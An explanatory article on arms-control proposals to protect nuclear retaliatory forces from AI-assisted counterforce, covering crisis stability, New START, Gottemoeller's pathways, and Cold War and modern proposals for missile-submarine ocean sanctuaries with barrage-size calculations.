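# Arms control to protect nuclear retaliatory forces from AI-enabled counterforce

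## Nuclear retaliation, counterforce and what an agreement could protect

A state that can strike back after a nuclear attack gives its enemies a strong reason not to attack. Arms control to protect retaliatory forces consists of agreements, most of them still only proposals, under which nuclear rivals would give up some ways of finding, following or destroying each other's retaliatory weapons. Strategists have discussed such agreements since the early 1970s, at first mainly for submarines. They have returned to the subject because forces that have stayed safe by hiding may not stay hidden. Satellites have become cheap and plentiful, and artificial intelligence (AI) can search the data they collect far faster than human analysts can.

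Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this fear, which runs through more than 100 recent Chinese studies reviewed by a New York Times correspondent. China has about 620 nuclear warheads in all, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed and more in storage, so China has far fewer to spare.

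### Second strike, counterforce and damage limitation

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. A force's ability to carry one out, called survivability, matters more to deterrence than the size of the arsenal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this is because attacking first is suicidal for either of two rivals as long as the other can still do unacceptable damage in return. Each side can only guess how much damage the other would consider unacceptable. A US Navy officer's thesis, *SSBN Survivability* (Hayes, 1982), recounts that in the 1960s US defense secretary Robert McNamara put it at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

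States seek survivability in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons across bombers, long-range missiles in hardened silos, and nuclear-powered submarines that carry long-range ballistic missiles (SSBNs). Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that they can move and hide. Britain relies on submarines alone.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or industry. Lalwani describes three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate, known as its second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) so that no order reaches the surviving weapons. NC3 consists of the warning sensors, links and command posts through which leaders direct nuclear forces. Or the attacker could build missile defences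 good enough to stop the retaliation in flight.

Damage limitation is a more modest aim: reducing the harm an enemy can do in a nuclear war, mainly by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. Its advocates think it worth having even if some weapons get through. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a model that the scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 to estimate how much of a larger Chinese mobile missile force on high alert would survive a US strike in the 2030s. It estimates that if American surveillance keeps improving, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities, but some advocates of better missile defence want future interceptors to be able to stop an attack of that size. Better tracking of launchers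 would leave fewer missiles to intercept, so from Beijing's perspective, better tracking and better missile defence are parts of the same threat.

The same analysis warns the United States against trying it, because half the US arsenal would have to stay in reserve against Russia, conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inland, and US forces could not count on controlling the air over China.

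### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Hayes reproduces a table by the analyst Gay Hammerman that sorts the US-Soviet balance by whether each side's retaliatory force could survive a first strike.

| | US retaliatory force invulnerable | US retaliatory force vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet retaliatory force invulnerable** | Best condition for both sides | Political and military advantage to the Soviet Union, which could strike first |
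| **Soviet retaliatory force vulnerable** | Political and military advantage to the United States, which could strike first | Highly unstable: strong temptation on both sides to launch a surprise attack |

Both societies are deliberately left vulnerable in all four cells. In the orthodox American theory of the 1970s, each country left its population exposed and protected its weapons. A government that could neither shield its own cities nor disarm its enemy had nothing to gain by striking first. If only one force is vulnerable, only one side is tempted to attack. If both are, each government has to worry about losing its own force and about what the other will do to avoid the same loss.

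That last problem is a lack of crisis stability, which exists when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Vulnerable weapons undermine this stability even when their owner does not want war, because a leader who believes an attack is coming must use them or lose them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of competitive AI development, argues that if AI-based intelligence could locate missiles and submarines, nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously and would move closer to hair-trigger alert. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a war.

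Arms-race stability means that neither side builds more weapons out of fear that its existing ones could be destroyed. The two kinds of stability are connected because a cycle in which each side builds in response to the other wastes money and can also produce weapons that make a first strike more attractive (Chyba, *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, 2020). China has built about 320 new missile silos, though analysts disagree about how much of its expansion comes from fear of a disarming attack.

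A measure that helps one kind of stability sometimes harms the other. Hammerman's example was a proposed mobile version of the American MX missile. Mobility would have made the missile hard to destroy, which helps stability in a crisis. It would also have made the missile hard to count, which can fuel an arms race because a rival unsure of the number may build to match the worst case. Every scheme for protecting hidden forces involves some form of this trade-off.

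Survivable forces are only part of what keeps the peace. *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), a United States Institute of Peace report by a bipartisan study group, defines strategic stability as a condition in which rivals see neither a compelling need nor a viable opportunity to use force against each other's vital interests. Protecting retaliatory forces is meant to reduce the opportunity, but it does little about the need, which depends on disputes over territory, allies and regimes.

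### The steps of an attack on hidden forces

To destroy a hidden force, an attacker must detect it, identify it, track it, decide to attack, strike, and assess the result. An attacker has little need to search for silos, since private researchers have found China's in commercial satellite images, but must still search for mobile launchers and submarines.

Detection on land has improved mostly because there are more satellites. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial imaging satellites. Two French SPOT satellites, of a type first launched in 1986, could photograph a given place once a day at a resolution of 10 metres. The company Planet's 21 SkySats averaged six visits a day at half a metre, and Planet planned to reach 30 visits a day. AI can help analyse the images by flagging changes across whole regions.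 At sea, Winter-Levy says, machine learning might combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and radar images of faint surface wakes to find a submarine that no single sensor reveals. He considers this extremely hard because seawater blocks most of the radiation that sensors use elsewhere, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles.

Identification means telling a missile launcher from a lorry or a decoy. Image-recognition software can do much of this sorting, but the side hiding the launchers tries to fool it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) examines a related problem, the detection of secret weapons programmes. AI analysis of satellite heat images has shown early promise there, but deliberate disguise still defeats much of it.

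Tracking is harder than either because launchers can move between satellite visits. Six visits a day leave gaps of about four hours, in which a truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres. Thirty visits would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometres. AI could narrow the search area by combining images with intercepted signals and other intelligence. Fetter and Sankaran also say that autonomous vehicles could in principle carry their own sensors, take updates from small satellites, and identify and follow launchers.

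AI could speed up the decision most of all. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science estimated that AI could let the United States shorten its nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, though nobody has demonstrated this. Daryl Kimball, writing in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options, and that they may trust it over their own judgment even when it presents wrong answers with confidence.

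AI helps less with the strike itself. A ballistic missile from another continent still takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a truck carrying a launcher can move 20 kilometres and escape unless a nearer sensor tracks it and corrects the missile's aim. Drones that wait close to the target remove much of the delay. In June 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit strategic bombers on their airfields. The last step is assessment, in which the attacker compares images from before and after the strike to learn whether it destroyed a launcher or a decoy. Software that detects changes can speed this up too, but an attacker that mistakes a destroyed decoy for a launcher will stop looking for the real one.

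Defenders can use the same technologies. Winter-Levy lists jamming, false sensor data, and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Fetter and Sankaran add that large constellations in low orbit could replace the few satellites that now carry nuclear communications and warn of attack, so an enemy could no longer disable either function by destroying a small number of targets.

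### Gottemoeller's standstill conundrum

Rose Gottemoeller led the US team that negotiated New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and later became deputy secretary general of NATO. *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) is a useful starting point because it forecasts where these technical trends lead and then discusses what governments might negotiate. The "standstill" is the position of a state that can no longer be sure of responding to a nuclear first strike.

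Other strategists had already argued that concealment was disappearing. Gottemoeller added that she expected the second-strike forces of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose their survivability at about the same time, in the 2040s (20 or 25 years after she wrote). She reasoned that all five are racing for the same sensors and analytic tools, and that none will let another keep a lead for long. She thought America's advantage in commercial imaging satellites, for example, would probably not last. She foresaw risky imbalances on the way to what she called "transparency parity".

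Her case is stronger on land than at sea. In 2021, satellites were already making Russian and Chinese mobile missiles harder to hide. She had long doubted that submarines would become easy to detect, and only recent progress in quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make sensors more sensitive, led her to wonder whether they might within the period she considers. By contrast, a study by Tom Stefanick, cited by Winter-Levy, concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond.

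Gottemoeller allows that equal exposure of nuclear forces might be called stabilising, since any extra missile a country built would be open to attack as soon as it was deployed. That argument concerns arms races. In a crisis, equal exposure looks much worse, and she says that every force would have to stand on high alert. This is the situation in the bottom right-hand cell of Hammerman's table. In Cold War theory, mutual vulnerability was stabilising because the societies were vulnerable but their retaliatory forces were not. When the forces are vulnerable too, both governments have a reason to fire first.

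The assumption of equal pace may also be wrong. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a successful counterforce strike is nearly impossible today because an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are and cannot destroy the silos before their missiles launch. It warns that a large lead in AI could change this for one country alone. This would correspond to one of the table's lopsided cells, and the country that was behind would have the most to gain from an agreement but the least to offer in return.

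Gottemoeller herself raises the main doubt about the premise, which is that detecting a mobile force is far easier than destroying all of it at once. Suppose that detection, identification, tracking, a timely decision and the strike each succeed 90 per cent of the time. The attacker would then destroy about 59 of 100 launchers on average. If AI raised every step to 99 per cent, about five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would still be below one per cent. This calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others, but one good sensor might expose them all, or one good decoy might save many. It still shows why a large improvement in tracking can leave an attacker well short of being able to carry out a disarming strike. Even one survivor could matter, since a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's count.

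Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is the closest recent test of counterforce. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into the country. It claimed to have destroyed 120 mobile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and Iran's salvoes shrank from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in later ones. This was a striking success against conventional missiles, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the surviving two-thirds of the force would have been catastrophic for the attacker.

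It is still reasonable to fear a disarming strike. Gottemoeller observes that American planners have prepared for one for almost 70 years without knowing how real the danger was. Governments build weapons and raise alert levels because of what they think a rival might be able to do, so an agreement can be useful before anyone has a working counterforce capability.

Gottemoeller proposes three pathways for negotiation. The first is a declaration of sanctuary, in which nuclear states agree not to target one another's second-strike forces. Her sanctuary covers those forces wherever they are, whereas in naval arms control the word usually means an agreed sea area where one side's missile submarines may patrol without being hunted. A declaration alone would offer weak protection, since no state can inspect another's target list, and she treats it as the basis for further measures.

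Her second pathway is predictability. States could exchange information about their retaliatory forces, discuss how to make them more survivable, set up secure real-time links between leaders, and even agree on measures to strengthen the direct defence of those forces. They could also extend an old treaty rule against interfering with national technical means (NTM), the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses from outside another's territory to check compliance. Protecting these sensors could also make retaliatory forces more vulnerable, because a satellite that counts missiles for a treaty may also help an attacker find them.

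The third is to limit technologies and weapons. Gottemoeller admits that the history of technology control is not encouraging, but she thinks some verifiable limits could give the sanctuary declaration substance. She would also keep ceilings on offensive forces so that no state could suddenly expand its arsenal. She adds that the sensing and data analysis that threaten hidden forces would also improve the monitoring of an agreement.

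### New START and the things an agreement can act on

New START worked mainly by counting. Its second article, in the text that appears as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one;
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
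- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its rule against interfering with NTM and its provisions for inspections and data exchanges. On-site inspections had already stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

Ceilings of this kind help survivability indirectly, by limiting how many warheads an attacker can aim at each target. They do not limit the attacker's ability to find targets, so a country could stay under all three ceilings while learning to follow every mobile missile its rival owned. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, favours arms control that addresses the qualities of weapons instead of their quantities. AI is hard to regulate in this way because it is software, it improves without any visible change in the hardware, and the program that finds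 a missile launcher may differ little from one that counts lorries. Most proposals therefore restrict something around the algorithm instead of the algorithm itself.

Agreements can restrict where forces operate, by keeping submarine hunters out of an agreed patrol area or satellites an agreed distance apart. They can restrict sensors, such as large sonar networks on the seabed, so that the software has less data to analyze. They can also limit the weapons used to act on a detection. The usual candidates are attack submarines, which navies build to hunt ships and other submarines, and missile interceptors. Agreements can require states to share information, but some disclosures carry risks. Advance notice of a missile test can prevent a false alarm, and a detailed declaration can prove that a state is keeping its promises, but a declaration that gives fresh locations would let an attacker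 skip the first steps of the search. Finally, an agreement can govern conduct while leaving every ship, satellite and computer in place, for example by forbidding navies to trail missile submarines, or by forbidding any attack, including a cyberattack, on the systems that would alert a government to the start of a nuclear war.

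## Ocean sanctuaries for missile submarines

A sanctuary for one country's missile submarines would be a defined area of ocean from which a rival would keep out its forces for anti-submarine warfare (ASW), meaning finding, tracking and destroying submarines. Those forces include attack submarines, sonar ships, patrol aircraft and underwater sensors. Strategists call ASW "strategic" when it targets missile submarines and "tactical" when it targets submarines that threaten ships.

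Some navies already have something close to a sanctuary without any agreement. They defend a sea area near home, called a bastion, so that their missile submarines can patrol there. Russia has bastions in the Arctic and the Pacific, and China has been trying to build one in the South China Sea. Most sanctuary proposals would have a rival promise to respect a bastion that already exists.

### Garwin's 1972 proposal

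In *Antisubmarine warfare and national security*, the IBM physicist Richard Garwin (1972) divided the hunt for a submarine into intelligence, detection, localization and destruction. In the same year he proposed wide ocean sanctuaries that would keep hunters too far away to attempt the last three. Hayes, whose thesis examines the plan in detail, notes that Garwin expected American submarines to survive without any agreement. Garwin wanted one to calm "exaggerated fears" that a leap in antisubmarine warfare might suddenly neutralise the fleet, and Hayes suspects that those fears helped to justify the expensive Trident submarine programme.

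Garwin said a sanctuary had to be large compared with the range of the hunters' sensors and weapons, so that an attack submarine could not wait just outside and still hear or hit its target. It also had to stay clear of merchant shipping lanes and the routes navies use to deploy, which limited its size. The plan did not require the owner's submarines to stay inside. A submarine that left would lose the agreement's protection but could still hide elsewhere.

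Missile submarines would be at risk on their way to the sanctuary during a conventional war. Both navies would be sinking each other's attack submarines, and a crew that heard a faint contact might not know which kind of submarine it had found. Garwin suggested that a missile submarine in transit could travel on the surface, or stay submerged and tow a buoy broadcasting a signal that identified it as a missile submarine bound for sanctuary. Because an attack submarine could tow the same buoy, the hunters could ask the submerged boat to surface so they could identify it.

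This procedure would require a crew trained to hide to announce its position to armed enemies during a war. Hayes thought compliance would depend on each side's fear of escalation and of losing its own missile submarines in return. The need for the procedure also shrank almost at once. Garwin probably had in mind the Soviet "Yankee" submarines, which had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. In 1972 the Soviet navy sent the first of its larger Delta submarines to sea. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* gives the range of the Delta's missile as 4,210 nautical miles, enough to reach nearly all of the United States from Arctic waters or the Sea of Okhotsk. A submarine with such a missile can patrol close to its base, though it may still need safe passage over a short distance.

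Hayes proposed taking complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates discussed compliance with their arms agreements. If violations continued, the injured side would probably abandon the treaty. He much preferred this slow procedure to letting the sanctuary's owner attack any unidentified submarine in the zone, which might belong to a third country. In a conventional war, the procedure would lapse, every attack submarine would become a legitimate target, and the owner would defend its sanctuary by force.

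### Soviet offers and American refusals

On 16 March 1982, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told a trade union congress that both sides could withdraw their missile submarines from their "present extensive combat patrol areas" and agree limits on where they cruised. Garwin's plan, by contrast, would have restricted the forces that hunt missile submarines and left the missile submarines free to roam.

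The White House responded the same day, calling the proposal "entirely self-serving" (Reagan Library, 1982). Officials argued that American submarines were invulnerable because they spread out over so much ocean, and that a smaller patrol area would make them easier to attack. They added that Soviet missiles already threatened a large part of the American land-based force, and that the Soviet Union now wanted to weaken confidence in the submarines as well.

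The military reasoning was sound. Soviet submarines with long-range missiles already stayed near home, so an agreement confining both fleets would have changed little for the Soviet navy but completely changed American practice. Hayes thought Moscow mainly wanted to push American submarines away from Soviet shores, because a missile launched from nearby arrives sooner and more accurately. Soviet negotiators had linked such attacks to limits on ASW in 1978. When the United States proposed banning tests of submarine missiles that fly low, fast paths to their targets, they replied that they might consider it within a broader agreement on surprise attack that included severe limits on ASW.

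A ban on anti-submarine forces in the sanctuaries would have conflicted with American war plans, which Tom Stefanick described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986). Early in a conventional war, or perhaps before the shooting started, American attack submarines would enter the Soviet bastions and begin sinking missile submarines with conventional torpedoes. The Navy expected the Soviet fleet to keep its own attack submarines at home to defend them, which would keep those submarines away from the convoys carrying supplies to Europe. A sanctuary would have freed them to attack the convoys. But Stefanick thought the plan was reckless, because it meant attacking part of the Soviet nuclear deterrent when leaders might still be trying to contain a small conflict.

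Mikhail Gorbachev returned to the subject in October 1987, in a speech in the Arctic port of Murmansk. He invited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to discuss scaling down naval and air activity in the Baltic, North, Norwegian and Greenland Seas (Gorbachev 1987, *Let the North of the globe, the Arctic, become a zone*). Possible measures included "the limitation of rivalry in anti-submarine weapons", notice of large exercises and the presence of foreign observers. He also suggested banning naval activity in agreed parts of international straits and busy shipping lanes. Ernie Regehr (2018), in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, reads this as a proposal for areas closed to submarine and airborne ASW, but the speech is less specific. Gorbachev named no submarine sanctuary, and his list of seas omitted the Barents, the home waters of the Soviet Northern Fleet.

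Other Soviet figures were more explicit. The Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace*, a hostile American account, attributes a proposal for submarine sanctuaries to the analyst Aleksey Arbatov, but acknowledges that Americans had raised the idea themselves at unofficial meetings with Soviet delegations. Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head of the US Navy, objected that Gorbachev's plan would remove Western ships and aircraft from waters vital to Europe's defence. When Gorbachev later proposed limits for the Pacific, The Christian Science Monitor's *Gorbachev's Sly Naval Proposals* repeated the convoy argument that zones in the Seas of Okhotsk and Japan would shelter Soviet missile submarines and free other Soviet submarines to threaten American and Japanese shipping.

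It is unclear how much Moscow wanted limits on ASW. Ambassador Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander, wrote in 1993 that Soviet negotiators had made no serious attempt to secure them in nine years of talks on the first START treaty. He thought this was because the Soviet Union relied mostly on land-based missiles and treated submarines as an afterthought. He was writing because Marshal Yevgeniy Shaposhnikov, the nominal commander of the former Soviet nuclear forces, had just revived the call for ASW-free zones, and because economic collapse and arms cuts seemed likely to push more Russian warheads to sea.

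Brooks thought the zones unnecessary anyway. He argued that no planner could count on sinking all or even most of a submarine force. Even a successful campaign would sink submarines one at a time over days or weeks, and he did not believe that any single loss would provoke a nuclear launch. He contrasted this with the position of a leader whose missile silos might all be destroyed in half an hour. The argument works best for a country with many submarines and a large force on land, and badly for Britain, which has no other nuclear weapons and usually has one submarine on patrol, so that a single sinking could remove its entire force at sea.

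### Hayes's half a sanctuary

Hayes looked for a version that Washington might accept. He thought a sanctuary could not increase American confidence, because the US Navy already considered its missile submarines safe. But the United States could offer the Soviet Union a sanctuary in exchange for a large concession, such as a reduction in the Soviet missiles that threatened American silos. The United States would keep its antisubmarine forces out of certain Soviet waters during peacetime and accept no limit on where its own missile submarines went. The parties could also draw zones off the American coasts to make the agreement look even. Hayes called the arrangement "half a sanctuary" because it would increase only Soviet confidence.

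He ruled out the Barents Sea, where the US Navy wanted to follow Soviet attack submarines. He suggested the Kara Sea instead, east of Novaya Zemlya. Submarines from the Murmansk area would have to cross the Barents to reach it, so they would travel on the surface along agreed coastal routes. In the Pacific he proposed the northern half of the Sea of Okhotsk or of the Sea of Japan.

The Soviet Union might not have conceded much in exchange for this plan, which offered its submarines protection where they needed it least. For eight months of the year, only powerful icebreakers can enter the Kara Sea, and then only occasionally. Sonar works less well under ice, and the Soviet navy could already defend waters so close to home. The ice might also have made it difficult to launch missiles.

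Allies had reasons to worry even about a narrow agreement. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian defence official, saw several risks in the West closing the Barents Sea to its own ASW forces. Western navies would have to exclude the zone from their surveillance, which could make it harder for Norway to maintain its role in NATO's surveillance of northern waters. As oil and gas companies moved into the area, Moscow might also press for restrictions along the neighbouring coasts. It could then use the sanctuary to claim preferential access to resources and to reopen the question of the boundary between the two countries' continental shelves.

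Japan would have objected because the United States had spent years urging it to pay more for defence against the growing Soviet fleet, and would now be giving part of that fleet a protected sea nearby. Hayes expected the damage in both regions to build up slowly, through changes that might not be apparent for many years.

### How large a sanctuary must be

A sanctuary boundary that keeps out anti-submarine forces also shows an attacker where submarines are likely to be. Whether this is dangerous depends on how many nuclear warheads the attacker would need to barrage the whole area.

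Suppose an attacker knows that a submarine is somewhere within a circle of radius R. Warheads arrive after a delay t, and in that time a submarine moving at speed v could have gone a distance vt in any direction. The circle therefore grows to a radius of R + vt. If each warhead destroys any submarine within a distance r, the number needed is roughly the area of the large circle divided by the area of a small one:

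N ≈ ((R + vt) / r)²

If an attacker initially knows a submarine's position to within 15 nautical miles, and the submarine can move at 5 knots during a one-hour delay, the circle that could contain it grows to a radius of 20 nautical miles. With a kill radius of 4 nautical miles per warhead, the attacker needs (20 / 4)², or 25, warheads for one submarine.

The kill radius is the least certain number. Carl Clawson, a retired US Navy officer whom Hayes quotes, said the true distance was unknown and guessed 3 to 5 nautical miles for a one-megaton explosion 1,000 feet down. The analyst Roger Speed used the same uncertainty, speed and delay, but estimated that about 150 one-megaton warheads could cover the areas holding 17 American submarines. That is about nine warheads per submarine, which implies a kill radius of about 6.7 miles. Clawson thought the shock could wreck delicate guidance instruments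 well beyond the distance at which it crushed a hull, so Speed's figure might apply to an attacker who only needed to stop the submarines from firing.

False contacts would sharply increase the number of warheads an attacker would need. Speed's estimate rose to about 800 if the attacker had 100 possible targets and could not tell which 17 were submarines.

If submarines must stay inside a sanctuary, an attacker can target the whole zone without finding them. Covering a circular zone of radius S would take about (S / r)² warheads, where r is the kill radius of each warhead, regardless of how many submarines were inside or when they were last detected. With a kill radius of 4 miles, a zone of radius 50 miles would take 156 warheads, and a zone of radius 100 miles would take 625. Attacking six submarines that had each been located to within 15 miles would take 150, so confining six submarines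 to the 50-mile zone would leave them about as exposed as if the enemy had already located them all that precisely.

In a 1980 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brian McCue calculated how much explosive power it would take to cover several whole bodies of water. He assumed a kill radius of 3.5 miles and added 35 per cent to allow for overlapping explosions and inaccurate missiles. He measured explosive power in equivalent megatons, the number of one-megaton warheads that would devastate the same area as the warheads used. The figures given here are taken from Hayes, who reproduces McCue's results.

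| Body of water | Area (thousand square nautical miles) | Equivalent megatons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aral Sea | 20 | 711 |
| Great Lakes | 75 | 2,664 |
| Caspian Sea | 115 | 4,086 |
| Hudson Bay | 356 | 12,647 |
| Sea of Okhotsk | 439 | 15,596 |
| Caribbean Sea | 566 | 20,108 |

In 1982 the American strategic arsenal totaled about 4,300 equivalent megatons and the Soviet arsenal about 8,000. Hayes concluded that neither side could barrage a large sanctuary, and that only inland waters such as the Aral Sea were small enough to be at risk. His conclusion depends heavily on the kill radius. With the 6.7-mile radius implied by Speed's estimate, the explosive power needed to barrage the Sea of Okhotsk falls to about 4,200 equivalent megatons, just within the American total.

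Smaller arsenals have since made the large zones safer. The United States and Russia now each deploy roughly 1,800 warheads, many with yields far below a megaton. Even if every warhead had a yield of one megaton, McCue's method suggests that an attacker using all 1,800 could cover about 51,000 square nautical miles, roughly a ninth of the Sea of Okhotsk, and would have none left for other targets.

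In the same formula, the number of warheads an attacker needs falls with the square of R, which shrinks with better sensors and software that combines their data. A sanctuary can keep R large by keeping sensors away. It helps if it is big enough that an attacker learns little from its boundary about where any submarine is, since the boundary of a small sanctuary may be the attacker's best clue. Letting submarines leave also helps, because an attacker who struck the whole zone could not be sure that all of them were in it.

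Negotiators could try to rule out the barrage weapon itself. To explode at depth, a warhead must survive hitting the sea, and analysts have proposed a ban on testing such "plunging" warheads. McCue suggested that every warhead in a missile test should carry a conventional charge that would destroy it at or above the surface. Hayes noted that a state could cheat by leaving the charge off one or two warheads in a larger test and blaming a malfunction. Both navies also had enough experience with nuclear weapons that drop into the sea and explode at a set depth to build a plunging warhead without a full test. Hayes still thought the ban worthwhile because it would have almost no downside for the United States.

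### Proving a violation

McCue pointed out that an advantage of a sanctuary is that the owner would be checking waters where its own ships and aircraft operate freely, whereas arms inspectors usually want access to another country's territory. The quality of verification would depend on how much the owner was willing to spend on patrols. This applies to a zone close to shore, but Hayes judged that Soviet forces could not have come close to certainty about detecting intruders in the open ocean.

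A sanctuary would be hard to enforce. A country asks for one when it fears a rival with better submarines and sensors, and such a country is badly placed to hear that rival's quietest submarines. Even if it did hear one, the rival could deny that its submarine was there. The country's evidence would probably be a sonar recording, and releasing it would show the rival how well the country can listen, so some countries would rather keep listening than report the intrusion.

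An underwater drone may leave better evidence of an intrusion, since a navy can sometimes recover it. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016, which gave it a physical object to display. Drones also make intrusion cheaper and put no crew at risk, so a modern agreement would have to name them. It would also have to address sensors that work from outside the sanctuary's boundary. Hayes asked whether the United States would need to dismantle parts of SOSUS, its network of listening devices on the seabed. Satellites can also observe a sanctuary without entering it.

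Third countries' navies create another gap, because an agreement between the United States and Russia could not close international waters to British or French submarines. In March 2018 the British submarine HMS Trenchant joined two American boats for an exercise under the Arctic ice. If Britain remained free to follow Russian missile submarines and share what it learned, an American promise to stay away would do much less to protect them. Britain and France would also want to know what protection their own missile submarines would get.

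The law of the sea makes it hard to justify closing a sanctuary to states that have not agreed to it. Zedalis (1979), in *Military Uses of Ocean Space and the Developing International Law*, describes the purpose of international law here as spreading shared benefits as widely as possible while rejecting exclusive claims that harm the wider community. Two governments can promise to keep their own forces out of an area with little legal difficulty, because each is only declining to use a freedom it has. Trying to keep everyone else out would be an exclusive claim, which other maritime states would have good reason to resist.

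### Russia's Arctic bastion

The case for a sanctuary is easiest to make in the Arctic. In 2018 Regehr counted at least seven Russian missile submarines based on the Kola Peninsula, near Murmansk. They can reach all their targets from home waters, so they have little reason to leave unless American attack submarines make those waters dangerous. If they did leave, they would probably head for the Atlantic and patrol closer to American and European coasts. That would shorten warning times and make it harder for both sides to take their land-based missiles off high alert. Regehr therefore proposed an attack-submarine exclusion zone in the Russian Arctic. The United States would designate its own zone in return, and both countries would keep their missile submarines away from each other's shores.

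He was building on a 2009 proposal by the physicists Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel, which relied more on declarations than on a treaty map. The United States would announce that its missile submarines would no longer patrol the North Atlantic, and would keep its attack submarines out of Russia's side of the Arctic. Russia would announce that its Northern Fleet's missile submarines would stay in the Arctic. This is a more even exchange than Brezhnev's. Russia would gain warning time and safer submarines, and the United States would be assured that Russian missiles would not appear off the East Coast. American submarines would give up some patrol areas but would not be confined to a small zone.

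American policy was moving the other way when Regehr wrote. In March 2018 the commander of the US submarine force described its main role as holding an adversary's strategic assets at risk from under the sea. This seems to have been more an ambition than an immediate danger. Regehr reports a planning assumption that tracking one missile submarine takes five attack submarines, so following all seven of Russia's northern missile submarines at once would have needed 35. The United States had 54 attack submarines worldwide and kept about 60 per cent of them in the Pacific. Regehr's worry was how Russian planners would respond to the declared intention, for example by building more submarines or preparing to fire early.

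Hayes's objection to the Barents Sea still applies to Regehr's zone. Russian attack submarines use the same northern waters as the missile submarines, so any zone that protects the missile submarines near their bases also protects the attack submarines. NATO navies want to know when attack submarines set out for the Atlantic. A zone further east would let them keep watching for this, but the missile submarines would have to make an exposed journey each time they went on patrol.

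### Chinese submarines and the partition of Asian seas

China's position in the South China Sea is weaker, and a sanctuary there would cause more trouble with its neighbours. In 2018 China had four missile submarines of its current type in service. They were noisy, and their missiles, with a range of 7,000 to 7,400 kilometres, could reach Alaska and Hawaii from Chinese waters but not the rest of the United States. The Simons Foundation's *Conjuring Chinese Nuclear Weapons Submarines in the Arctic* (2019) identifies only two reasons for such submarines to leave a bastion: to bring more targets within range, or to escape attack submarines that have entered it to hunt them. A sanctuary would address the threat from attack submarines, but reaching more targets from the bastion requires a longer-range missile, which China has been developing.

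Tong Zhao's *Tides of Change* (2018) argues that China would need large numbers of ordinary warships and aircraft to defend a bastion for this fleet, and that its neighbours could easily see them as an attempt to dominate the region and restrict navigation. A sanctuary agreed with Washington might reduce the need for some of those forces, but the United States would also be recognising a special Chinese military zone in a sea where several countries have competing territorial claims. Holst had the same fear about the Barents Sea, where fewer neighbours were involved.

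Zhao does not recommend a formal sanctuary. He notes that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union endorsed one during the Cold War. Some of the limits on anti-submarine warfare discussed then were very hard to verify or conflicted with freedom of navigation, while others would have interfered with third countries or benefited one side more than the other. He thinks distrust and the secrecy around submarines also rule out a verifiable agreement between China and the United States.

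Clifford Singer (2017), who directed an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, made a far more ambitious proposal to divide the seas among the nuclear powers. He was trying to solve a different problem. If several countries' missile submarines patrol the same waters, the victim of a nuclear attack may not know whom to retaliate against. Separate patrol areas would let it rule out some suspects.

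In the most elaborate version, each power would have a coastal zone in which only it could collect data that might reveal a submarine's location. Singer's candidates include the South China Sea, the Gulf of Mexico, the North Sea, and the Andaman Sea or part of the Bay of Bengal. Each power would also have a larger patrol zone farther out, where other countries could sail conventionally armed warships but could not trail its missile submarines. Nuclear-free waters would separate different countries' patrol zones. Lines of underwater sensors would monitor the boundaries, with international monitoring of the outer ones.

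Under Singer's proposal, unlike Garwin's, submarines would have to prove that they had stayed inside their sanctuary. Each would carry a sealed navigation unit that occasionally, perhaps once a day, released enough information to show that the submarine had not crossed into a nuclear-free zone. A drone could carry this information away from the submarine before transmitting it.

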